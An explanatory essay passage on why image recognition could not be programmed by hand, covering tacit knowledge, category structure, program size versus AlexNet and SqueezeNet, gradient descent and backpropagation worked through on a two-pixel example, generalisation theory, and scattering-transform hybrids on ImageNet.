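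People can sometimes write down knowledge that was once tacit. Professional chick sexers sort about a thousand day-old chicks an hour into males and females, and this was long a favourite example of a skill that only years of practice could teach. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified a small structure that tends to bulge in males and to be flat or hollow in females. They tested people with no experience on 18 photographs, including some unusually hard cases, and these people did little better than chance. After reading where to look and what shape to look for, the same people did about as well as a group of experts on those photographs.

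Experts' visual knowledge can sometimes be put into words, but these instructions were written for people. They rely on a reader who can already find the structure in the photograph and see whether it bulges. A programmer would have to define "bulges" in terms of pixels, and would face the same problem as with the edges and shadows of the cat.

Asking people how they recognise things does not work because their knowledge is tacit, but scientists could still find out by studying vision from the outside. People cannot feel how they digest food, yet physiologists worked it out. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the brains of cats and found cells that respond to edges at particular angles. SIFT and HOG work at roughly this level. But vision science has progressed slowly, and nobody has yet described the later stages, which lead to "ear" and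 "cat", in a way that an engineer could copy into a program.

### Categories without definitions

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that a programmer can avoid the question of how people see by defining everyday concepts such as "cat". Board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball against a wall are all games, but Wittgenstein could find nothing that they all share and that makes them games. Some involve competition, some involve skill and some are merely amusing. He called these overlapping similarities family resemblance, because one member of a family may have the father's nose and another his walk, with no single trait common to them all.

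Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea in 1975. They took six broad categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), each with 20 items that other people had already rated for how good an example of the category they were. Then 400 students listed attributes, such as "has wheels", for six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so every item had lists from 20 students. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and added up the weights for each item. A car would score higher than an elevator because more of the other vehicles share its attributes.

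Very few attributes applied to all 20 members of a category, and most of those were too general to separate it from other categories. The totals closely followed the ratings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 in the six categories, where 1 would mean the same order. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared two.

Such ratings alone do not prove that a category has no definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though "odd number" has an exact definition. The attribute lists are better evidence, because the students could have listed a defining attribute and rarely did.

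Even so, the lack of definitions is a poor explanation for the failure of hand-written vision. The score that Rosch and Mervis computed is a short program that checks each attribute, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The road schema in VISIONS also combined graded evidence. Programmers need attributes that a computer can check, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and "has wheels" is no easier to check in a photograph than "is a vehicle". A precise definition may also be useless for recognising things in pictures. A biologist can define a domestic cat by its descent or its DNA, which covers hairless cats and cats with folded ears, but the 150,528 numbers of the picture include neither descent nor DNA.

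### Rules that interfere with each other

Handwritten rules in general run into the kind of trouble that a house without shutters caused in VISIONS. A classifier for 1,000 categories might confuse any of 499,500 pairs of categories. Widening the range of ear angles accepted for cats also affects how well the classifier separates them from foxes, corgis and several other breeds of dog. The programmer may add a rule that an animal with a long muzzle is not a cat, then come across a Siamese in profile and need an exception to that rule too. Guzmán had the same problem with SEE on drawings of plain blocks.

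The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code and thousands of contributors. Engineers can maintain so many interacting rules because they divide the code into parts with agreed behaviour and test each part separately. For example, they can check whether a routine for reading a file returns the stored bytes. But nobody can specify what a routine for detecting pointed ears should do, except by pointing at pictures and saying which ones contain them.

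A team writing rules by hand could test every change on the 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures and see at once what it had broken, and coding agents may now make the rules easier to maintain. That would help with interference between rules, but choosing rules by their score on examples is already a slow form of training. The maintenance problem therefore comes mostly from the lack of a specification of how to recognise things, and only partly from the number of rules.

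### Is the program too long?

In 1950 Turing guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. They would have to work every day of the year, since 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is just over a billion.

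AlexNet's weights take up 240 megabytes, or 1.9 billion bits, which is nearly twice Turing's figure. But a much smaller network can match its accuracy. Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016), in *SqueezeNet*, dropped the fully connected layers, where nearly all of AlexNet's weights are, and designed the convolutional layers to need fewer weights. In the first of SqueezeNet's building blocks, 16 small filters condense 96 sets of inputs to 16, and 128 more filters take those 16 as input. This takes 11,920 weights, including biases, whereas 128 ordinary 3 by 3 filters applied to all 96 inputs would take 110,720. The whole network has 1,248,424 weights.

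After training SqueezeNet, Iandola and colleagues set the least important weights to zero and stored the remaining 421,098 as 6-bit codes. The compressed network took up 0.47 megabytes. Its top-5 accuracy was 80.3%, the same as that of the AlexNet copy they used for comparison, and its top-1 accuracy was slightly higher. Its top-5 error of 19.7% was within the range for a single AlexNet network but well above the contest entry's.

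At Turing's rate, one person could write those 3.8 million bits in a little over ten years, and his sixty workers could finish in about nine weeks. The bit count leaves out the code that runs the network, but that code is short and people already write it by hand.

Newer networks have not reduced the total number of weights by much. The smallest network found with AlexNet's accuracy is a version of EtinyNet, designed for cheap, low-power chips in *An Ultra-low Power TinyML System for Real-time Visual Processing at Edge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It has 446,000 weights, about 320,000 of them in the last layer, which leaves about 126,000 to compute the features. *STResNet & STYOLO* (Sah and Kumar, 2026) reports a network that needs 950,000 weights to reach a top-1 accuracy of 58.8%. None of the smaller networks in its comparison, which omits EtinyNet, gets above 50.6%.

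| Network, as stored | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Millions of bits | Years for one person at 1,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, uncompressed | 57.2% | 80.3% | 1,920 | 5,260 |
| AlexNet, compressed | 57.2% | 80.3% | 55 | 151 |
| SqueezeNet, uncompressed | 57.5% | 80.3% | 38 | 105 |
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 57.5% | 80.3% | 3.8 | 10 |
| Smallest EtinyNet, assuming 8 bits per weight | 59.3% | 81.2% | 3.6 | 10 |

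Compressed weights are denser than ordinary code, so comparing their sizes directly understates how much code a programmer would have to write to match them. As plain text, 0.47 megabytes is about 12,000 lines of 40 characters. If source code typically shrinks to a fifth of its size when compressed, the equivalent is nearer 59,000 lines, and companies routinely write programs of that length.

Length alone is therefore a weak explanation, but the calculation has two limits. First, Iandola and colleagues found their small network by training a larger one and compressing it, so they showed that a short program exists but gave no evidence that a person could find one any other way. Second, explicit design requires a program whose author understands every part. Such a program might be far longer than the shortest one that works, though nobody knows by how much, because a network can use the same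 weight for many purposes at once and a readable program usually can't.

An experiment with handwritten digits separates length from difficulty more sharply. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, stored a classifier with 105,866 weights in 2,060 bytes, and it still got 98.6% of the digits in a standard test right. The file holds a seed, which is a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time, and a list z of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each. The receiving computer uses the seed to regenerate a large random table W₀ and a set of random starting weights b₀. Leaving out one negligible term, it then calculates all the weights θ as

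θ = tanh(W₀z + b₀)

where tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts only z.

Turing could have written 2,060 bytes in about 17 days. But changing any one number in z shifts nearly all 105,866 weights by small random amounts, so no single number has a meaning a person could reason about. There are 2^16,384 possible lists, a number with 4,933 digits, and a person would have no better way of finding a good one than trying them. This task has only ten categories and is far easier than ImageNet. Dhayalkar did not train a whole ImageNet classifier in this form.

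### Cues that people do not notice

It is even harder to know which bits to write if some of them encode patterns that people never notice. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 43% of AlexNet's and 22% of those from ResNet-50, a more accurate network. Many researchers concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

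Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that pictures with conflicting cues force a choice between the cues, so they instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse people and networks performed. In their tests, convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, and networks with newer architectures and training methods depended on it considerably less. The two results are partly compatible, since a network that relies on small pieces of outline could still call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Either way, these networks don't weigh the evidence as people do. But texture and local outlines are at least visible, and a programmer could write features for them, as the designers of local binary patterns and SIFT did.

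Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues at MIT found stranger cues in 2019 while studying adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. Suppose y is +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and f(x) is a feature of picture x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if y·f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an opponent chooses, for each picture, the permitted small change δ that makes this value lowest. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. A faint pattern spread over 150,528 numbers can easily be non-robust, because tiny changes to all of them add up.

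To test whether classifiers really use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered small pictures from ten categories until a trained network assigned each one to a particular wrong category. They then used the wrong categories as training labels, so every picture of a dog was labelled "frog", though a person would still plainly see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, against 10% for guessing. The visible dogs and frogs would have led it to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and these must resemble patterns that occur in real frogs. The researchers therefore called adversarial examples features, not bugs. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples that carry no such useful pattern, so some of them are bugs, but this does not refute the original result.

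No one could have written these features by describing what they see. In principle, a scientist could discover the patterns with instruments, as astronomers discover things in wavelengths the eye cannot detect, and then write formulas for them. But the instrument would be a statistical analysis of many labelled pictures, so the numbers in the formulas would come from examples.

But a hand-written classifier may not need these patterns. People reach an error of about 5% on ImageNet without noticing them, and networks trained to resist small alterations have still beaten AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The experiments show that a programmer cannot expect to copy what a standard trained network does, but they don't rule out a different program built on cues that people can see.

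### Turing's proposal: teach the machine

Turing wanted a quicker method than hiring the sixty programmers, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that people would have little to write. The experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could choose a suitable change.

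Turing proposed teaching a machine because the program would take too long to write by hand. Length now looks like the lesser difficulty, at least for classifying photographs. His expectation that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it has lasted better. He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Such a teacher does not need to put tacit knowledge into words.

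Turing also saw that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the machine cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted other channels as well. A label can carry more information than a reward or punishment. Choosing one of 1,000 categories conveys at most about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels in the ImageNet training set convey at most about 12 million bits, roughly three times the size of the compressed SqueezeNet. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied the labels by looking at pictures and saying what was there, as Polanyi's witness did with the printed noses.

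## How does training find a classifier that nobody could write?

The workers who labelled the ImageNet pictures could recognise a cat without being able to explain how, and a training algorithm needs only their labels. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, developed a mathematical theory of how machines could learn such skills. He called a program learned if a machine has acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". One of his examples was recognising tables, which people learn to do even though they find it hard to state the algorithm they use.

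Valiant's learner can draw random examples of a concept and ask a teacher, who could be a human expert, whether a particular case is an example. Valiant limited what the teacher may do, because a teacher who could choose the order of the examples could use two of them as 0 and 1 to spell out a finished program in binary. The learner succeeds if it very probably produces, in a feasible amount of computing time, a program that is rarely wrong on cases like those it drew.

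Leslie Valiant used an urn of marbles to show why a limited sample can be enough. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. Drawing 200 × (S + ln 100) marbles is enough to be 99% sure that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten types, that is about 2,900 marbles, even if the urn holds billions.

### A classifier for two pixels

AlexNet's training algorithm was a form of gradient descent, which a picture of two pixels is enough to demonstrate. Let x₁ be the brightness of the left pixel and x₂ that of the right, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier has two weights and gives the probability p that the picture shows an edge with its light side on the left:

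p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

This is the logistic function, which turns any weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the same as AlexNet's, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. It is −log p for a picture labelled "edge" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "not edge".

The partial derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as one weight w increases and the others stay fixed. The list of these derivatives for all the weights is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step against its derivative:

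w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

Here ε is the learning rate. For the two-pixel classifier, the derivative for weight i is (p − y)xᵢ, where y is 1 for "edge" and 0 for "not edge". Each weight therefore changes in proportion to the error, p − y, and to the brightness of its pixel.

Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The first picture is (1, 0), labelled "edge". The weighted sum is 0, so the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The error is −0.5 and only the left pixel is bright, so the step changes the weights to (0.5, 0). The output for the same picture is now 0.622 and the loss is 0.474. The second picture is (0, 1), labelled "not edge". The output is again 0.5, but the error is +0.5 and only the right pixel is bright, so the weights become (0.5, −0.5).

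The weighted sum is now half the difference between the two pixels. It is the same for (0.9, 0.6) as for the darker picture (0.4, 0.1), so it measures contrast rather than overall brightness. People wrote this kind of difference into the formulas for SIFT and HOG, but here it came from two pictures, two labels and a rule for reducing the loss. After 100 passes through the two pictures, the weights reach about 4.6 and −4.6, and the output for (1, 0) rises to 0.99.

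### Passing the error back through the layers

A single weighted sum can't detect edges in both directions. The pixel pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are edges, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not. No choice of two weights and a bias classifies all four correctly, because if brightening either pixel alone pushes the sum over the threshold, brightening both pushes it further over. Two layers can solve the problem if one unit in the first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the second layer adds them.

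But the labels give no target for the units in the first layer. Backpropagation gets round this by using the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each earlier weight contributed to the loss. Take a network with one unit in its first layer, h = max(0, u·x₁), whose output p is the logistic function of v·h. As long as h is positive, the derivatives are:

∂L/∂v = (p − y) · h

∂L/∂u = (p − y) · v · x₁

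With u = 0.5, v = 1 and the picture (1, 0) labelled "edge", h is 0.5, p is 0.622 and the error is −0.378. The derivatives are −0.189 for v and −0.378 for u. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises v to 1.189 and u to 0.878, and the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.302. The error is multiplied by v on its way back to u because v determines how strongly h affects the output. In a deeper network the algorithm repeats this multiplication layer by layer. If a unit feeds several later units, the algorithm adds up what comes back from each.

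If u and v both started at 0, both derivatives would be 0 and training would never change them. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore started AlexNet with small random weights, mostly within 0.02 of zero. They also set the initial biases in several layers to 1, so that the units received positive inputs and could pass the error back.

The ReLU helped too. The tanh function, an older choice, flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3 its slope is about 0.01, so the error shrinks about a hundredfold going back through the unit. A ReLU with a positive input passes the error back unchanged. In a test on small pictures, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh units.

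### AlexNet's training run

AlexNet used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of pictures instead of the whole training set. Each batch had 128 pictures. If g is a weight's derivative averaged over the batch, the update was:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·g

w ← w + v

Here v is a running total of recent steps, called momentum. If g stays the same for many batches, the steps grow to about ten times their usual size, and if it keeps changing sign, they mostly cancel out. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers usually add it to prevent overfitting, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also helped the network fit its training pictures. They reduced the learning rate ε three times, from 0.01 to 0.00001.

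Training went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, or 108 million presentations, and updated every weight roughly 840,000 times. It took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, so the cards processed between 208 and 250 pictures a second.

Backpropagation made this practical by calculating all the derivatives in one pass back through the layers. Cotra describes a simpler search that makes small random changes to the weights, tests them and keeps the best, but she notes that it takes too much computation with billions of weights. Measuring AlexNet's derivatives one at a time would also have been impractical. It would have meant changing one weight slightly, running the network on the batch again, and repeating this 61 million times. If a training step takes three times as long as running the network, a single update would have taken the same two cards more than four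 months.

Training turned the first layer's filters from grids of random numbers into detectors of edges and coloured blobs. The edge detectors are striped patterns, similar to the two-pixel difference filter but larger. They also resemble the edge measurements in SIFT and HOG and the responses that Hubel and Wiesel found in the brains of cats.

The later layers are harder to picture, but Krizhevsky and colleagues tested one of them indirectly. They took the 4,096 numbers from the last layer before the output and looked for training pictures whose numbers were close to those of a test picture. The matches for a dog or an elephant showed the same kind of animal in various poses, although their pixels were generally not close to those of the test picture. For a picture of a leopard, the network's other four guesses were all kinds of cat. The loss penalises a wrong guess of "jaguar" exactly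 as much as one of "toaster", so the grouping must come from what the pictures have in common.

Valiant proved that three classes of concept are learnable and left open whether many more are. If not, he argued, a teacher of complicated concepts would have to identify the intermediate concepts, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer does. Nobody gave AlexNet labels for intermediate concepts such as edges, fur or ears. People chose the number of layers, and training set the layers' weights using only labels for the final categories.

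Training can't find every program, though. Valiant himself gave encryption as a counterexample. A good cipher is a short program, but even someone who can choose messages and see them encrypted cannot work out the program in any feasible time. So even if a small network could recognise cats, gradient descent was not guaranteed to find it. Researchers discovered that gradient descent does find such networks for photographs, but other tasks need their own evidence.

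### What people still supply

People choose a family of possible programs, a set of examples, a measure of success and a learning rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that all these ingredients are explicit. Anyone training a network can record every weight, output and derivative at every step. In their view, the process is still hard to understand because the ingredients interact in complicated ways.

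Labelled examples replace the description that nobody could write. A written rule for "cat" has to cover every cat that anyone might photograph, in terms a computer can measure. A labeller only has to recognise what is in one picture, which people can already do. Labellers can also work separately, because their labels don't affect each other, whereas a new rule for dogs may well break the rule for foxes. A wrong label does limited damage, since the category has roughly a thousand other pictures. If each label takes ten seconds, 1.2 million of them take about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of one person's working time.

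But labels specify a classifier less completely than a description does. In the two-pixel example, the rule "the left pixel is white" also fits both labelled pictures. It would call the picture (1, 1) an edge, while the difference filter gives that picture a 0.5 probability of being one. Since both rules fit the labels, which one training finds depends on the form of the program and the way it is trained. The same is true of AlexNet, where a great many settings of the weights would fit the training labels but classify new pictures differently.

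### Twelve million bits for 61 million weights

AlexNet's 1.2 million training labels carry at most about 10 bits each, or 12 million bits in total, which is about a fifth of a bit per weight. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered this too little to prevent considerable overfitting, so they used data augmentation and dropout. A network with so many weights could in principle memorise its training labels and be useless on new pictures.

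Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can memorise their training data. They replaced the labels of a standard set of pictures with random ones, which left no pattern to learn, and popular networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this was awkward for classical statistical learning theory. The theory guarantees a small gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones if the family of programs is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels. A straight line drawn through a thousand scattered points cannot memorise them, so if it fits well, it has probably found a real trend. Networks that fit random labels don't meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues also switched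 off data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and the networks did only slightly worse on new pictures, so these precautions cannot be the main reason networks generalise.

Adding weights can even reduce a model's error on new examples. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that as a model grows, this error first falls and then rises, which is the pattern taught in textbooks. It peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit all its training examples, then falls again. One explanation is that a larger family contains more programs that fit the examples, including smoother ones.

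According to most current explanations, training favours simple programs among all those that fit. Giving the two-pixel classifier a third pixel that is black in every training picture shows one way this might happen. Any weight for that pixel, even 1,000, fits the labels equally well, but the derivative for that weight is (p − y) × 0, so a weight that starts at 0 stays there. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models, showing that gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for networks like AlexNet. The preference for simple programs may not come mainly from gradient descent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks suggesting that the architecture alone can produce the preference and that ReLUs matter a good deal. The paper also identifies tasks on which the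 preference does harm.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old mathematics already covers all this. One of his formulas limits the error by the size of the trained program after compression, however many weights it has. If the compressed program takes up C bits and there were n training examples, then, leaving out some small terms,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √(0.35 · C / n)

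The formula holds with high probability if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples and nobody adapted the compression scheme to the training examples. The table applies the formula to the file sizes given earlier for AlexNet, SqueezeNet and the 2,060-byte digit classifier, assuming the digit classifier was trained on the usual 60,000 digits.

| Classifier | Bits | Training examples | Largest gap allowed, in percentage points |
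|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, uncompressed | 1.9 billion | 1.2 million | 2,350 |
| AlexNet, compressed | 55 million | 1.2 million | 400 |
| SqueezeNet, compressed | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 105 |
| Digit classifier | 16,480 | 60,000 | 31 |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this simple formula guarantees nothing for either ImageNet network. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points, an ImageNet classifier would have to fit into about 17 kilobytes. The guarantee for the digit classifier is real but weak, since its actual error was 1.4%. Wilson cites more refined versions of the formula that give meaningful limits for networks with millions or even billions of weights. The table still shows why compressed size is a better guide than the number of weights.

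*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its account, successful learning depends on the total probability given, before any data arrive, to all the models close to the truth. A bigger network need not do worse, because many of its weight settings may behave in nearly the same way.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think an explanation is still missing. Whether a program counts as simple depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that links an individual program's simplicity to its success on new examples. The compression formula gives a useful limit only if the programs that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the data. They suggest that people may create some of the simplicity when they collect and sort the examples. Simon and colleagues list regularities that many natural images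 share, such as structure that repeats at different scales. They also report that networks with different architectures, or trained on different sets of pictures, often end up with similar internal features, although how similar they look depends on the measure.

Wilson and his critics agree on the mathematics, and they agree that a network needs a preference that suits its data. They disagree about whether anyone has explained why a preference for simplicity suits photographs. I find no such explanation in the formula, which takes the compressed size as given.

 

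Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a future theory, but they call present understanding "primitive" and note that researchers found most training methods by trial and error.

### Design and search

When nobody can explain why a program works, we lose a way to show that it will work on inputs nobody has tried. By contrast, a programmer can explain a program that sorts a list of numbers by swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order until no such neighbours remain. Each swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, so the program must stop. When it stops, no neighbours are in the wrong order, so the list is sorted, and this argument applies to every list.

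Someone could instead train a network until it sorts a million random lists without a mistake. They could then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million lists of the same kind. That confidence would not extend to longer lists or lists with many repeated numbers.

A programmer designs a program from parts they understand and can explain why it works. Training instead uses an algorithm to search for a network by trying out settings and keeping those that score better, so the only evidence that the network works is the test it passed. AlexNet's test was a good one, because with 150,000 pictures, chance could have shifted the contest entry's 15.3% error by only about 0.2 percentage points either way. But that figure applies only to pictures collected in the same way as the test set, and we can't tell from it why the network gets any particular picture right.

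Most engineering combines understanding with search. Programmers test their code, and AlexNet's designers settled parts of its architecture by trial. But when written code fails, the programmer usually finds out why and corrects both the code and the mistaken belief behind it. A step of gradient descent changes 61 million numbers and produces no explanation. People relied on search long before computers. Farmers improved their crops by selective breeding without knowing any genetics, and doctors vaccinated against smallpox before anyone knew what a virus was.

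A search can still produce parts that people understand. Evolution is also a search, and the functions of the hearts and bones it produced are fairly plain. Similarly, an engineer can recognise AlexNet's edge filters at a glance. Researchers can study a trained network to try to work out the rest, but they have to check their account against the network, because nobody used that account to build it.

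A designer's account can also be wrong, but other people can examine it. Mackworth could find the failures in Roberts's program just by reading about it, whereas nobody could find AlexNet's mistakes by reading its weights.

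## How much of a trained classifier can be replaced by hand-made parts?

An engineer could use a formula to write filters much like those in AlexNet's first layer, so people can make at least some of a trained classifier by hand. To test how much, some researchers have set parts of a network with formulas, trained only the rest, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Others have studied part of a trained network until they understood it, then written their own version.

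### The scattering transform

The most thorough attempt at fixing parts in advance is the scattering transform, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his students developed from about 2010. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, describe it as a convolutional network in which nobody trains the filters. They are wavelets, small striped patterns that fade out towards the edges and whose values add up to zero, so they give no response to an even surface. The transform has four steps:

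1. Slide wavelets of several sizes and angles over the picture. Each comes as a pair with the same stripes, one shifted by a quarter of a stripe cycle, and gives two numbers a and b at every position.
2. Replace each pair by its modulus, √(a² + b²).
3. Average the results over a neighbourhood, such as 16 by 16 pixels.
4. Apply a second set of wavelets to the output of step 2, then take the modulus and average again.

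If x is the picture, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is the averaging filter and ⋆ means sliding a filter over something, the two rounds produce

S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

The modulus makes the output less sensitive to small shifts. Suppose the stripes of a tabby's fur give a = 3 and b = 4 at some spot. If the cat moves by a quarter of a stripe cycle, a becomes −4 and b becomes 3, but the modulus is 5 both times. Without the modulus, the positive and negative responses would cancel out in the averaging, and very little information about the fur would remain.

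Averaging extends this tolerance to shifts that are small compared with the neighbourhood, but it loses information. A patch with stripes all over it and a patch with stronger stripes on one side can have the same average. The second round recovers much of this difference by measuring how the stripes' strength varies across the patch. The second wavelet only needs to be larger than the first, since the modulus removes most of the fine variation.

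Wavelets also cope with small deformations because they are short. Stretching the fur by 5% turns stripes that repeat every 4 pixels into stripes that repeat every 4.2. A wavelet that covers only two or three stripes still matches them well. A pattern of a hundred stripes would be five whole stripes out of step by its far end, and its response would nearly vanish. Mallat proved a general limit in 2012. If a deformation moves every point by at most d pixels and stretches the picture locally by at most a fraction r, then, leaving out one smaller term,

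change in the output ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (d / 2ᴶ + r)

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the picture's pixel values, 2ᴶ is the width of the averaging neighbourhood and C is a constant. The output therefore changes gradually as the deformation grows. No comparable guarantee came with AlexNet.

People choose only a few numbers here. Four sizes and eight angles give 32 wavelets. The second round uses the six pairs in which the second size is larger than the first, each with 8 × 8 combinations of angles, which adds 384 numbers. Together with the 32 from the first round and the plain average, that makes 417 numbers per colour, or 1,251 for each neighbourhood. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 by 14 such neighbourhoods. Oyallon and Mallat point out that the first-round numbers are very similar to SIFT, which has nothing like the second round.

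For small, simple pictures, a linear classifier on top of fixed scattering is nearly enough. It does well on handwritten digits and textures, where pictures in one category differ mainly by shifts and deformations. On photographs of objects in the Caltech and CIFAR collections, Oyallon and Mallat got much better results than earlier systems with unlearned features.

### Fixed features on ImageNet

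Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) tried the scattering transform on ImageNet in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*. A linear classifier on top of the transform reached a top-5 accuracy of 44.7%. The median entry in the 2010 contest got about 42% on a somewhat different set of categories. So features that people derived entirely from geometry, without fitting them to data, were enough for a linear classifier to do about as well as the typical 2010 entry.

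Zarka and colleagues then replaced the linear classifier with one like AlexNet's last three layers, which has more than 20 million fitted numbers. Accuracy rose to 65.3%, but even this large trained classifier could not make up for features that had not been fitted to photographs. The PyTorch copy of AlexNet reaches 79.1%, almost 14 percentage points higher.

Adding one learned component closed this gap. Zarka and colleagues inserted a dictionary between the scattering transform and the classifier. It is a table of 2,048 patterns, each a list of 256 numbers. At every position in the picture, the network describes the local scattering numbers as a sum of a few of these patterns. If β stands for the scattering numbers after a step that condenses them from 1,539 to 256 (this version of the transform produces slightly more numbers per position), D for the dictionary and α for the amounts of each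 pattern, then the network looks for the α that minimises

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ · Σα, with no negative amounts

The first term penalises a poor description and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary. Suppose two patterns do not overlap and β contains 5 units of one and 0.5 of the other. With λ = 1, the best α has 4 units of the first pattern and none of the second. The dictionary thus filters out weak matches and slightly reduces strong ones. In the trained network, only about 4% of the amounts in α were above zero, or roughly 80 patterns at each position.

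With the dictionary, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 73.7% for the linear classifier and from 65.3% to 81.0% for the larger one. The 81.0% is higher than the PyTorch AlexNet's accuracy but slightly below the 81.8% that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported for a single network.

The dictionary improves accuracy largely by discarding information. The description Dα differed from β by about half of β's size, yet when Zarka and colleagues gave the classifier Dα, it reached 79.3% accuracy, against 65.3% with the full scattering numbers. They interpret the discarded part as clutter, meaning variation between pictures of the same category that does little to tell categories apart. Geometry determines which changes a shift or a stretch can cause, but not which of the remaining patterns are clutter, and the network learned that from the labels.

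The dictionary has only about 500,000 numbers. The condensing step has another 3.5 million, but replacing it with one fitted without labels, or leaving it out, lowered accuracy by less than two points. To write the dictionary by hand, though, a person would have to choose 2,048 patterns of scattering numbers, which are no easier to think up than AlexNet's weights. Zarka and colleagues left the study of individual patterns for later.

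Zarka and colleagues accepted lower accuracy to get a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network finds α in twelve repeated steps, each of which works like a layer with a ReLU. When they let training adjust these steps separately from the dictionary, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.7%, above AlexNet's figure, but the steps no longer computed the α in the formula and nobody could say what they did compute. Even the 81.0% version doesn't meet the condition of the theorem, which guarantees that the steps reach the right answer if the number of patterns in use, multiplied by the largest overlap between any two, is below one half. In the trained network that product was about 60. They therefore had to run the network to check, and found that the twelve steps got within about 2% of the right answer, measured by squared error.

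### Fisher vectors and other mixtures

Classifiers built on hand-designed features from before 2012 also become more accurate when people train more of what comes after the features. In *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, Perronnin and Larlus (2015) kept the Fisher vector, the summary of local patches that the contest's leading teams had used in 2011 and 2012, and added fully connected layers trained with labels by backpropagation. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, report four such layers and a top-5 accuracy of 78.4%, citing private communication. In the same comparison, Fisher vectors with the older linear support vector machine scored 74.3%, and a common copy of AlexNet scored 80.1%.

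Below its four trained layers, the 78.4% system worked the same way as the contest entries. It came within two points of AlexNet without trained local features. But it is a poor example of hand-built vision, because training determined every number that connects a summary of edge directions with a category.

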